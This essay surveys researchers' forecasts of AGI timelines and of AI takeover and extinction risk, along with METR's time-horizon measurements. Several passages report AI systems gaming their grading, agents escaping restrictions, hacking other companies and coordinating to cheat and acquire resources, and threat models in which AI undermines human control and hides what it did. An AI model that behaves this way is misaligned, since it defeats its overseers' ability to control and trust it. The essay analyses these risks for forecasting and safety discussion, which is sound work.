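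Training rewards models for high scores over real help, and they are learning to game the grading. If this goes far enough, the most reliable way to keep scoring well might be to control the people and computers that do the scoring. Christiano says reward training could motivate agents to undermine human control, seek power and hide what they have done, in pursuit of goals that coincided with reward during training. The Forbes Australia journalist Shivaune Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, also reports this as Christiano's main worry in Toronto.

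He doesn't think the problem is hopeless. According to Patel's summary, he thinks better graders and fixes for known exploits will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of controlling a superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will work out the rest while they are rapidly improving. Relying on this is awkward, because people would have to trust the AIs' alignment work before they knew how to align them.

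OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months. Christiano's forecast ranges from several months to several years. He considers the evidence very uncertain on how much fully automated research would speed itself up, but thinks six months of it could bring more algorithmic progress than the field has made since the transformer appeared nearly a decade ago. He expects the result to be superintelligence, and expects people to permanently lose control of it unless alignment has improved by then.

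He also doubts that companies could stop partway, because a rival could steal the model and carry on. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that the board member, speaking as a private citizen, wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms until they fix their security, which could take six to twelve months. Following this advice would hurt OpenAI, so it is hard to dismiss as promotion for the company.

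### Greenblatt and Shlegeris

In a 2025 interview, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within four years and a 50% chance within eight, which puts his median at about 2033. By April 2026 his median was early 2031, and he gave a 25% chance by mid-2028. He later said that on reflection he had pushed his estimates back slightly, and that his views weren't very stable.

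In August, on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, he again put full automation at around 2030 or 2031. He expected AI that can learn any job and do it better than any human in about 2033. He gave these dates before METR published its findings on Anthropic in November.

Greenblatt expects AI research to be automated early because developers can train models directly for it. They can give a model thousands of small research tasks, such as training a tiny network to a given standard in less time, and a computer can score the results. The score also reflects partial progress, whereas a mathematician often can't tell whether a proof is nearly finished. He expects the transfer of skill from small tasks to large ones to be fairly good, though "not amazing".

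Greenblatt's median guess is that full automation would bring four or five years' worth of progress in one year. He and Patel imagined researchers in the days of GPT-3 building a model as good as Claude Mythos within a year on the chips they had. The real Mythos probably took over a thousand times as much computation to train as GPT-3. Patel objected that AI had produced many specific results in mathematics but no new theory comparable to group theory, and that AI research might need ideas of that kind. Greenblatt replied that machine learning depends much less on deep ideas and much more on good intuition about experiments.

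In 2026 his colleague Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, put the chance of AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, but he gave no date. He also thinks the AI Futures Model roughly matches his views on how long it would take to get from weak AGI to superintelligence. StationLM's *Ryan Greenblatt* (2026), a machine-written summary of the August interview, gives Greenblatt's estimate as 35% to 40% by 2040.

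### Hubinger and Hinton

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill all humans within ten years at more than 10%, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. He gave the estimate after a colleague resigned with a public warning. Hubinger considers current models low-risk, so nearly all of that danger must come from models that do not exist yet.

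Hubinger's 10% is more pessimistic than Shlegeris's 35%, because Hubinger is estimating the chance of extinction within ten years and Shlegeris the chance of an AI takeover. Greenblatt thinks an AI takeover would carry about a 25% chance of human extinction within the following 300 years, and Shlegeris mostly agrees with him about what a takeover would involve. On those figures, a 35% chance of takeover comes to about a 9% chance of extinction, much of it after the first ten years.

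Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told the BBC the same month that a 10% risk of extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". His numbers do not show a clear trend. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and saying in April 2024 that the existential threat was "more than 50%". At another event he gave a 20% chance of catastrophic harm within 20 years and added that such numbers "are all just gut feelings", according to dig.watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. In Toronto in November he said that superintelligence was closer than expected, without naming a year.

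### What a risk implies about a date

AIs can't take over before someone builds an AI capable of it. A forecast of takeover by some date therefore sets a minimum for the chance that such an AI exists by then:

chance of takeover by a date = chance that capable AI exists by then × chance of takeover by then if it does

Shlegeris's 35% estimate implies at least a 35% chance that AI capable of takeover arrives within ten years, because the chance that such an AI would take over can't exceed 100%. If he puts that chance at 50%, the chance that the AI arrives is 70%. Even if he were certain that it would arrive within the decade, he would have to give it at least a 35% chance of taking over.

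| Who and when | Statement | Type | Implied chance of arrival before 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | Date for AI that could build a Dyson sphere | About 15%, and more for AGI |
| Christiano, September 2026 | 15% loss of control within three years | Risk by a date | At least 15% |
| Christiano, November 2026 | One-third chance of superintelligence within a year, without a slowdown | Date | At least one-third, without a slowdown |
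| Christiano, November 2026 | "Something like a coin flip" on takeover within three years, at full speed | Risk by a date | At least about 50%, at full speed |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 25% by mid-2028, 50% by early 2031 | Date for full automation of AI research | Nearly 40%, by interpolation |
| Shlegeris, 2026 | 35% takeover within ten years | Risk by a date | No minimum (at least 35% by 2036) |
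| Hubinger, September 2026 | Over 10% extinction within ten years | Risk by a date | No minimum (over 10% by 2036) |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% extinction "not unreasonable" | Risk without a reported deadline | No minimum |

Of the researchers in this section, only Christiano gives an estimate implying that the relevant AI will probably arrive before the 2030s. He sees about a 50% chance of an AI takeover by then if nobody slows development. Since he presumably doesn't think a capable AI would be certain to take over, his chance of one arriving under that condition should be well above 50%. Greenblatt's dates imply that full automation of AI research by the end of 2029 is somewhat less likely than not.

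A ten-year risk is much less informative. If the yearly risk behind Shlegeris's 35% were constant, the chance of a takeover before 2030 would be about 15%. But most forecasts of this kind have the risk rising as AI improves, so the chance before 2030 could be much lower.

An AI could also be capable of takeover without meeting every definition of AGI. Christiano thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could leave humans very little chance of controlling it. Such a system might not be able to do most physical jobs, which the summit survey's definition required.

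### Why the warnings became more urgent

New evidence about capabilities explains most of the change in dates. Greenblatt (2025), for example, writes in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought AI might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025. Instead, time horizons were doubling about every 135 days, which was faster than the historical 210 days but not a large jump. By the following spring he had moved his median about two years earlier, citing faster progress and more help from AI in research. The worst reports of AI misbehaviour came out after that, so they can't explain his revision.

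Christiano told Patel that he was thinking of hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems produced in about a month, and of METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. This was quite a change from his earlier forecast, which gave AI only an 8% chance of Olympiad gold by 2025. His picture of the danger has changed less. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, notes that, apart from the timing, Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016.

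But Christiano raised the alarm in September, before METR's report came out in November. He already had OpenAI's prediction of automated research within 18 months. Todd scored past forecasts and found that a good rule would have been to assume that whatever company leaders expected in six months would take six to eighteen. If the same factor of one to three applied to OpenAI's prediction, counting from September 2026, full automation would arrive between early 2028 and early 2031. The rule comes from much shorter forecasts, so it may not apply here, though the result happens to be nearly the same range as Greenblatt's 25% and 50% dates.

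Evidence of misbehaviour mainly affects how dangerous AI looks, whenever it arrives. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents at OpenAI escaped their restrictions and reached the internet in May, then hacked other companies in July. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and acquire resources. Christiano wrote in September that recent incidents had shown that the danger of reward training was more than theoretical, and the summer's events probably raised his estimate of the risk a lot.

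How far they should raise it is open to dispute. Greenblatt and Patel argued at length over whether agents that break into a company to cheat on a task are an early version of agents that would take over the world. The incidents fit Christiano's account of models gaming their grading, but they don't show that the same tendency would lead a much more capable system to seek power in general, and most current models behave well most of the time. The hacking was also evidence about capabilities, so the two explanations partly overlap.

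The clearest signs of peer influence come from November. The mathematical statistician Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, wrote that Christiano's interview had contributed to his move towards earlier dates, and that Christiano's standing gave his words considerable weight. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that simply extending the trend gave superintelligence within a year. She thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their comments. Cotra now works at METR, whose staff produced the finding and which grew out of Christiano's Alignment Research Center.

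So when five such people move their dates in the same month, their revisions are much less than five independent pieces of evidence, and may be closer to one, the METR investigation. This doesn't make the revisions unreasonable, because METR saw internal data that outsiders could not and was willing to disagree with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

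Mowshowitz complains that many of the November revisions belatedly corrected earlier failures to update. He asks why anyone needed three people from METR to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. One fair answer is that AI companies have an interest in appearing to move fast, so an outside check was worth waiting for.

Not everyone has moved to shorter timelines. Erdil, one of the critics of MIRI's "stories of doom", debated Kokotajlo in late November in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AIs better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. Both thought that even a 20% chance was high enough for society to need a serious plan.

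### "Meaningful" and "high" are not probabilities

A sceptic can fairly object that the phrases in the headlines are vague. Christiano's "meaningful" meant 4% within one year and 15% within three. His "high" is less clear. Wells reports that Christiano found it hard to say what a high risk was, and the coin-flip estimate applies only to development at full speed. His three-year estimate in November, allowing for a possible slowdown, could be anywhere from just over 15% to just under 50%.

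The headline of Constantin's article says "about 10%", but Christiano's own words were less exact: "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". If he was thinking in orders of magnitude, anything above about 3% is closer to 10% than to 1%, including the 4% he gave in September. The comparison alone therefore doesn't prove that his one-year estimate had risen. Better evidence is his remark in the same interview that the risk had gone from hypothetical to "pretty severe" over the next six to twelve months.

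He also wrote in September that his figures express a subjective belief and do not come from a model that gives precise or stable estimates. They will also be hard to check, because a year without a takeover is the most likely outcome whether the risk is 1%, 4% or 10%. His one-third chance of superintelligence by November 2027 is easier to test, but it assumes that developers do not slow down, so it cannot be tested if they follow his advice to do so.

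## Pessimists who expect AGI to need new ideas and perhaps decades

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, the former MIRI researcher, is more pessimistic about alignment than Christiano but expects AGI much later. He thinks nobody has good reason to believe any current idea would produce an aligned AGI, and that everyone will die if AGI arrives within five years. In *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (July 2023), he gave AGI a 3% to 10% chance of arriving in the next 10 to 15 years and put his median at about 2075.

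He put a further 40% to 45% on the following 45 years or so. The middle of each range works out to about 0.5% a year at first and nearly 1% a year later. He published his estimates reluctantly because he had almost no idea how much more people would need to understand before they could build AGI.

His view has changed little since. He put the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 at 0.5% to 1% in the comments on *Do confident short timelines make sense?* (2025), his written dialogue with the alignment researcher Abram Demski. In 2026 he put the chance of AGI within the next five or ten years at around 5%, and said that a decade earlier he would have given less than 2%.

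Part of the gap between him and other forecasters comes from his definition. By AGI he means something that changes the world as humanity does, by working out how to work things out and then using the results to build powerful things. An AI that did most people's jobs by recombining existing human knowledge would not qualify. He also thinks a narrower system, such as one that searched for ways to build machines atom by atom, could kill everyone without being AGI, so a catastrophe could come before the late date he gives for AGI.

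### Ideas that have to come in order

Benson-Tilsen expects the first AGI to combine a number of major ideas about intelligence. His examples include probability, search and gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training. He thinks some of the necessary ideas are still missing, though he doesn't hold this very strongly. Finding them takes exceptional thinkers, and many of the ideas depend on earlier ones, so adding researchers barely speeds up their discovery. Many people who recently joined the field are also scaling up or varying existing ideas.

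This is his answer to the researcher Carl Shulman, who argues that AGI is unusually likely in any given year now. Shulman reasons that developers are increasing computing power much faster than before, so they are quickly passing through the amounts AGI might need. Benson-Tilsen accepts this reasoning if every necessary input is growing that fast, but he thinks original thought about intelligence is growing only a little. Shulman adds that with enough computing power, developers could simulate evolution, the largest of Cotra's biological anchors. Benson-Tilsen broadly agrees, but expects the first attempts to produce nothing interesting, because designing an artificial world in which intelligence evolves would take new ideas.

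He suggested modelling the wait with Erlang distributions, which describe how long a given number of events take to happen one after another at a steady average rate. Suppose, for illustration, that each missing idea takes ten years on average.

| Missing ideas | Chance of finding them all within five years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 7 years |
| 2 | 9% | 17 years |
| 3 | 1.4% | 27 years |
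| 5 | 0.02% | 47 years |

Benson-Tilsen's 2023 median was about 52 years away, which corresponds to five or six missing ideas at this pace. If only one idea is missing, the same model gives a median of seven years. Giving each row a one-in-four chance yields about a 12% chance of AGI within five years, and four-fifths of that comes from the case where only one idea is missing. The date therefore depends mostly on how many ideas are missing, which Benson-Tilsen says he doesn't know.

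### "No blockers" and "we just need X"

Benson-Tilsen argues that removing the known obstacles to AGI does not supply a design for it. He compares this to bridges, which don't hold weight just because nothing is stopping them; someone has to know how to build one. He is responding to an argument he often hears, that AGI could arrive at any time because the old obstacles have gone.

Kokotajlo objected that some things do succeed unless something gets in the way, as when breeders improve animals without understanding much of the biology. Benson-Tilsen answered that breeders start with animals that evolution has already refined, and that AI developers have no comparable stock of working minds. If developers were modifying detailed simulations of human brains, he would expect AGI substantially sooner.

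Developers have something a little like that stock, because they train LLMs on a vast amount of human writing. But Benson-Tilsen thinks the writing preserves the results of thought and very little of the process. For example, mathematicians publish a proof without the failed attempts, and they could not describe most of what went on in their heads even if they tried.

Benson-Tilsen argues that the first working example of a technique is rarely the most powerful one. He is responding to people who tell him that AGI needs just one more thing, such as memory, continual learning or self-play, and who conclude that AGI must be close when a paper demonstrates some version of it. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, shows that self-play works. But he thinks children's self-play is much richer than playing a board game against a copy of oneself, so AlphaZero's success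 doesn't mean that developers have most of what self-play could offer.

That is a good answer to someone who infers a date from a single paper. It is less convincing after a long run of successes, which must be some evidence of how much is left to do. Benson-Tilsen replies that when an LLM does something that seemed to require general intelligence, people conclude only that the LLM is more intelligent than they thought. He thinks they should also conclude that the task required less intelligence than they thought.

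This reply could explain away any success. Demski worried that "creativity" would come to mean whatever AI can't do yet. Benson-Tilsen finds demands for precise tests frustrating, because a system might pass one in an uninteresting way. But he did predict that in the next few years LLMs probably wouldn't invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians, do insightful science on their own, or match their then-current performance with 300 times less training data. (He later thought the 300 should perhaps have been 1,000 or 3,000.) The mathematics that AI produced in 2026 is directly relevant to the first prediction.

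### Can a system trained on human work go beyond it?

When the dialogue began, Demski largely agreed with AI 2027. He put the chance of rapidly self-improving general intelligence at about 50% by 2029 and, at one point, 60% by 2030. He admitted that his views depended heavily on whom he had talked to most recently. His median for superintelligence was decades away after time with Benson-Tilsen but less than ten years away after time with Kokotajlo.

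Demski argued that it would be an odd coincidence if AI stopped improving at around human level. By his rough comparison, GPT-1 wrote like a primary-school pupil in 2018, GPT-3 like a high-school student in 2020 and GPT-4 like an undergraduate in 2023. That progression gives no reason to expect AI to stop at the level of the best human experts.

Benson-Tilsen replied that the training data come from humans, so one would expect progress to slow at human level. He distinguishes between producing an idea and copying it. Children work out for themselves what a chair is and then learn that it is called a "chair", whereas an LLM gets the concept mostly from what people have written. A student who reinvents a known theorem without help has still produced the idea, even though it isn't new to the world. On this view, an LLM could know more than any expert but be little help in finding the ideas that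 AGI needs.

Demski conceded that this defeated his argument as he had stated it, but he thought newer training methods had already raised the limit on what models can do. A model that only predicts text can at best match what people write. In 2022 developers began training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, which raises the limit to what people can recognise as good. Since late 2024 they have also trained models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which can include answers that no human could have found.

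But this doesn't account for Demski's 50% estimate. He said he would give superintelligence at most a 10% chance by July 2030 if training runs kept growing until then and nothing else changed. Most of his estimate therefore depended on methods that nobody had invented yet. By his count, developers had been making a change of this size about once every two years, which would leave time for only one or two more before AIs substantially helped with the research.

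He also reported that, even with these methods, LLMs asked to prove a new theorem usually gave a plausible argument with a hidden error, often assuming what they were supposed to prove. Newer models made the same kind of mistake, but it was harder to spot. Demski blamed training that rewards models for giving people what they ask for. If he is right, this is a failure of alignment and perhaps easier to fix than a lack of ability.

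Demski compared the rapid progress of recent years to water rising behind a dam. Benson-Tilsen said the water had risen because another dam upstream, human data, had been opened. That dam was now fully open, he said, so the past rate of progress was a poor guide to the future. Demski answered that the water from the first dam might burst a second. He said that even an AI with no ideas of its own could combine everything published about AI and turn it into working code. A professor's plan that now takes thirty years of students' work might then take a few weeks, and researchers could try all the ideas that nobody has had time to test.

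Benson-Tilsen accepts that AI will speed up the relevant research, but he doubts the speed-up will be much more than twofold. Most researchers never have the kind of idea he means, and more free time wouldn't change that. In the illustrative model with five missing ideas, a twofold speed-up cuts the median wait from 47 years to 23, while a tenfold speed-up cuts it to less than five. So the timeline depends heavily on whether AI helps people have new ideas or only test them.

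He seems less sure about this than about the rest. In 2026 he discussed a scenario in which AI takes over routine technical work and about a hundred thousand scientists turn to whatever is still missing. He said he had not considered this before and that it would substantially shorten his timelines, though he didn't yet see why it was likely.

### Failure costs less in capability research

At a live debate between the two men, an audience member used a familiar argument for pessimism against Demski. Alignment pessimists say that developers may fix every problem anyone can name and still die of one nobody thought of. The audience member argued that LLMs, by the same reasoning, probably have weaknesses nobody has named yet, so a list of fixes for the known ones doesn't show that AGI is near.

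Demski replied that when a new training method fails, researchers can try another the next month and keep going until something works, but they may get no second attempt if a superintelligence turns out to be misaligned. Someone can therefore be optimistic about AI's capabilities and pessimistic about its safety without contradiction.

Being able to retry makes eventual success more likely but doesn't determine when it will come, because each attempt takes time. Retrying also works best when failures are easy to see. Benson-Tilsen argues that benchmarks favour short tasks with clear answers, so researchers could improve their scores for years without noticing that some deeper ability was missing.

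By the end of the dialogue, Demski had lowered his estimate to about 30%. In the meantime he had read Benson-Tilsen's 2023 post and *A Bear Case* by Thane Ruthenis, which predicts that reinforcement learning on LLMs won't generalise meaningfully beyond tasks with easily checked answers. Since Demski's estimates tend to follow his latest conversations, the drop is weak evidence that his earlier estimate was wrong. Benson-Tilsen still couldn't see how anyone reached 30%, although he said he would have had little to argue about with someone who said 10%.

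One commenter also objected to early dates but thought the main weakness of LLMs was a different one from the one Benson-Tilsen had picked. The commenter said they were bad at getting things done, since they couldn't run a vending machine business or reliably finish a children's video game. If AI became a competent agent, the commenter would put at least 75% on early AGI, and handling realistic software tasks of 8 to 16 hours would be enough. Greenblatt of Redwood Research has since reported AI completing much larger tasks, at least where the results are easy to check. Progress of this kind gives Benson-Tilsen less reason than the commenter to change his mind, because he said in 2025 that he wouldn't be surprised if AI soon managed vending machines or drove cars.

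### A new method that arrives with little warning

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that learns the way the brain does, agrees that AGI needs something new. In *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025), he writes that LLMs won't reach superintelligence, "not soon, not ever", whatever developers add to them. He expects someone to discover a different kind of learning algorithm that will get there.

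Byrnes infers from the human brain that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't found yet. He thinks the cortex is more or less a single learning algorithm, repeated across about 100 million similar units, and that it accounts for most of human intelligence. The genome that specifies the brain is small, and people went from farming to building rockets with the same brain design. An AI with that core wouldn't need separate research projects to prepare it for robotics or industrial design, because it could learn these fields by itself, as people do.

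Byrnes argues that a much better method could exist without anyone having found it yet, even though it would make a lot of money, because a problem can have a simple solution and still take a long time to solve. One of his examples is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics that nobody had proved when he wrote in 2025, despite a long-standing million-dollar prize. He expects LLMs to help people find the missing algorithm only in the way that search engines and programming tools do.

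After the discovery, he thinks one gaming graphics card could be enough to train a human-level system, with a thousandth of the computation that developers were using for LLMs in 2022. Going from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take up to 30 person-years of research, compared with millions in AI 2027. In calendar time, that would be two years at most and possibly no time at all, since a single training run might go from one to the other.

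Byrnes expects such a sudden change because the two kinds of system learn differently. LLMs acquire human knowledge quickly by imitation, so they become useful early and then reach a limit. A brain-like system would have to build its understanding almost from scratch, as AlphaZero did. Most of the work would go into making it useful at all, and a system that could reach human level would need little more work to surpass it. The method might therefore look like an obscure branch of AI with a few minor uses until shortly before superintelligence.

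In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL*, Byrnes argued in the summer of 2026 that newer training methods had not changed this basic picture, because an hour of reinforcement learning on a chip puts far less information into a model than an hour of imitation does. He contrasts LLMs with AlphaZero, which surpassed centuries of human chess and Go in 72-hour training runs without learning from human games. If he is right, Demski's higher limits exist in theory, but LLMs have made little progress towards them. Several commenters objected that a small amount of information can matter a great deal if it changes how a model reasons or what it pursues. Byrnes largely accepts this, so comparing amounts of information can't by itself establish what LLMs will be unable to do.

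### Why this makes Byrnes more pessimistic

Byrnes finds the idea that LLMs will stall worrying, though many people find it reassuring. He calls it wildly over-optimistic to put the chance of doom at 50% or less.

Most plans for controlling AI depend on features of LLMs that Byrnes expects to disappear. Governments can monitor a few companies with enormous data centres, but they could hardly monitor the tens of thousands of groups that he thinks would be able to train a brain-like superintelligence. Researchers hope to study each generation of AI before building the next, but a two-year takeoff would leave almost no time for that. They also hope AIs will help with alignment, but Byrnes thinks that by the time brain-like AIs could do so, they would find it much easier to invent superintelligence.

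Byrnes also expects brain-like AI to be harder to align. LLMs pick up much of their behaviour by imitating people, which gives them a partly human character. A system that learned in another way would not inherit this, and he argues that without a conceptual breakthrough it would be deceptive and indifferent to whether anyone lived or died. He also thinks it could survive without people soon after appearing, whereas Cotra considers self-sufficient AI a fairly late milestone.

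Even campaigns against AI worry him a little, because campaigners talk mostly about LLMs, so researchers who are trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful can present themselves as allies. He thinks most of these researchers sincerely believe their work makes AI safer.

Greenblatt replied that he expects someone to build a weaker version of any new method first and combine it with LLMs, which would bring the method into use gradually. He also expects early versions to be inefficient. He thinks a developer with a huge data centre would train a system that automated much of AI research well over a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. He adds that modern LLMs took years to develop, even though their core could be explained in about 30 pages.

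He also questions the AlphaZero comparison. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that AlphaZero needed roughly 30 to 300 times more computation to go from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations of human ability. Greenblatt expects slower returns when AIs match top experts in other work, at about 1.2 standard deviations for each tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, the same gain would require nearly 40,000 times more computation.

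Byrnes and Greenblatt disagree largely about whether a half-finished version of Byrnes's method would be useful. If it improved an LLM even slightly, companies would notice and invest, and the takeoff would be slower and easier to see. If LLMs were already better at everything it could do, few people would pay attention until it was nearly complete. Byrnes has no working example of his method, so his figure of 30 person-years is a guess. Greenblatt objects to how suddenly Byrnes expects the method to arrive, and Byrnes could be wrong about that and still be right that LLMs will stall.

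### Needing a new method doesn't mean a late date

In June 2025, Byrnes's estimate was "probably 5 to 25 years", or about 2030 to 2050. He doubts that anyone will succeed in less than five years, but he doesn't rule it out. Getting from the first LLMs in 2018 to GPT-4 took five years, including building large data centres and training many experts, which he thinks the next method could mostly do without.

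Alexander (2026), in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, argues that even people who dismiss LLMs should take early dates seriously. He uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb on which something that has lasted a number of years will probably last about as long again. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so the next idea of that importance should take about nine more. Alexander gives it a 25% chance of arriving within three years. His figures fit a simple formula, in which *a* is the number of years since the last such advance:

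chance of the next advance within *t* years = *t* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

The first two rows below use Alexander's starting points. The third applies the same formula to an advance as fundamental as neural networks, though he does not think AGI will need such an advance.

| Last advance of this size | Years ago | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 2017 | 9 | 2029 | 2035 | 25% |
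| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 | 2031 | 2042 | 16% |
| Neural networks, 1950s | About 70 | About 2049 | About 2096 | 4% |

The rule can support a date close to Kokotajlo's or one later than Benson-Tilsen's, depending on how fundamental the missing idea is. It also covers the wait for only one advance, while Benson-Tilsen thinks AGI probably needs several. The next important idea may not be the one that leads to AGI. Alexander does show that "LLMs can't do it" is a poor reason for confidence that AGI is decades away.

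Alexander also argues, without relying on the rule, that new methods have allowed progress to continue when older ones stopped improving. Companies have little reason to gamble on an alternative while LLMs still get better with scale. If LLMs stalled, companies could try the many proposals they already have, using computing power that took years to build up. He therefore expects that a stall would cause only a few months of confusion before progress resumed at about the old rate. That seems plausible if one of the existing proposals works, but Benson-Tilsen doubts that anyone has had the necessary ideas yet.

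### Projects that take decades

Benson-Tilsen's main practical complaint is that people trying to prevent extinction neglect slow projects. If every funder correctly believes that work for the next ten years matters most, and each pays for the few projects at the top of the same list, those projects get too much money and one that would help in thirty years gets nothing. People then stop proposing slow projects because they don't expect funding, and funders see no good ones to support.

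He particularly wants more work on enhancing human intelligence. He reasons that if alignment is too hard for today's people but more intelligent people could solve it, then having those people a year sooner is almost as good as delaying AGI by a year. Yudkowsky has also supported the idea but doubted there would be time.

The value of such a project depends on the timeline. As a rough calculation, suppose parents could use genetic methods to have much more intelligent children from 2032, and the first of those children began research at 20, in 2052. Benson-Tilsen's 2023 figures imply only about a 20% chance of AGI before then, so the project would probably finish in time. Byrnes's range ends in about 2050, so on his view the project would probably finish too late. But even Ben, the invented forecaster with a median of 2033, gives a one-in-four chance that AGI arrives in 2045 or later, which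 is some reason to spend something on slow projects.

If AGI is far off, people can fund quick projects later, but a twenty-year project that starts in 2045 will not be ready for AGI in 2055. A stronger objection to favoring long projects is that Benson-Tilsen may be wrong that everyone dies if AGI comes within five years. If nothing can help in that case, the money should go to cases where it can. But someone who thinks that an international slowdown or better monitoring might prevent disaster in 2030 has good reason to spend more on the near term. Benson-Tilsen himself supports alignment research and a moratorium on making AI more capable, and he and Demski want all AGI research to stop now.

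His other unusual proposal is to develop a very deep form of empathy. Someone who understood AI developers well enough might get them to really take in that success would kill everyone. He calls this an extremely high bar and thinks therapists and others with related skills have not pushed themselves far enough to reach it.

Byrnes has different priorities because he expects so little time between the first signs of a new method and superintelligence. He wants researchers to work out now how to align and test brain-like AI, while it still looks irrelevant. He does this work himself by studying how the brain produces human motives. He points out that people routinely plan 25 years ahead for retirement and climate change. For his own work, he doesn't think it matters much whether superintelligence is 5 or 25 years away, and he spends little time on the question.

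## Whether present methods lead to AGI: the evidence so far

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes worked out most of their arguments before 2026, so results from that year are a fair test of them. If LLMs are close to the limit of what they can learn from human work, they should struggle as tasks get longer and fail at problems that no human has solved. So far they have kept improving at both longer tasks and unsolved problems wherever a computer can check the answer. Their record is much weaker on work that people have to judge, and the dispute over dates is now largely about how long that weakness will last.

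### How METR measures time horizons

The best-known evidence on longer tasks is METR's time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR estimates the length of most tasks by paying professionals with about five years' experience to attempt them and taking the geometric mean of the successful times. It runs the AI six times on each task, and reviewers check the runs for cheating. Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results.

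METR then fits a curve that relates the AI's success rate to the human time *t*. In the formula below, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ [1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*b*]

If *h* is 27 hours and *b* is set to 1 for illustration, the AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours, but reaches 99% only on tasks of about 16 minutes. It would fail an hour-long task about once in 28 attempts.

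Success rates vary more from task to task than the curve shows. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So a horizon depends on both which tasks an AI can do at all and how often it makes mistakes.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about 60 minutes, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-estimated it with more tasks. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were reporting horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). They estimated that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing roughly tenfold every year.

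This was close to what Cotra had expected in January, when her median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours. By March she thought her forecast was much too low because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, as she explained in Planned Obsolescence. It isn't clear whether progress then slowed or METR's new tasks were harder for AI than the old ones.

The measurements also became less reliable as the horizons grew. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's January set had 31 tasks that should take people eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. It later warned that any figure above 16 hours from the January set was unreliable, so it needed new tasks.

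Two reanalyses suggest that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The trend could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, and ErnestScribbler has asked for the data needed to check.

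Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that easier range between GPT-4 in 2023, which had a time horizon of under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so trends that include those years look faster than they should. The growth from one hour to 27 hours came after the models had crossed that range.

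### Extrapolating to a year of work

A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times 27 hours, or about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 22 months, so the horizon would reach a working year in about October 2028. The table repeats the calculation with the doubling times that METR estimated in January for different periods.

| Doubling time | Period it describes | Wait from November 2026 | One-year horizon |
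|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | Since 2024 | 18 months | May 2028 |
| 3.6 months | METR's November 2026 estimate | 22 months | October 2028 |
| 131 days | Since 2023 | 27 months | February 2029 |
| 196 days | 2019 to 2025 | 40 months | March 2030 |

Only the slowest trend puts the date after the 2020s. The date would fall in the 2030s only if the doubling time averaged more than about six months from now on.

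As long as horizons grow tenfold a year, errors in the starting point or the threshold have little effect on the projected date for replacing a researcher. If today's horizons are overestimated by a factor of 2.3, that date is about four months later. If replacing a researcher takes a ten-year horizon instead of a one-year one, the date is a year later, in late 2029.

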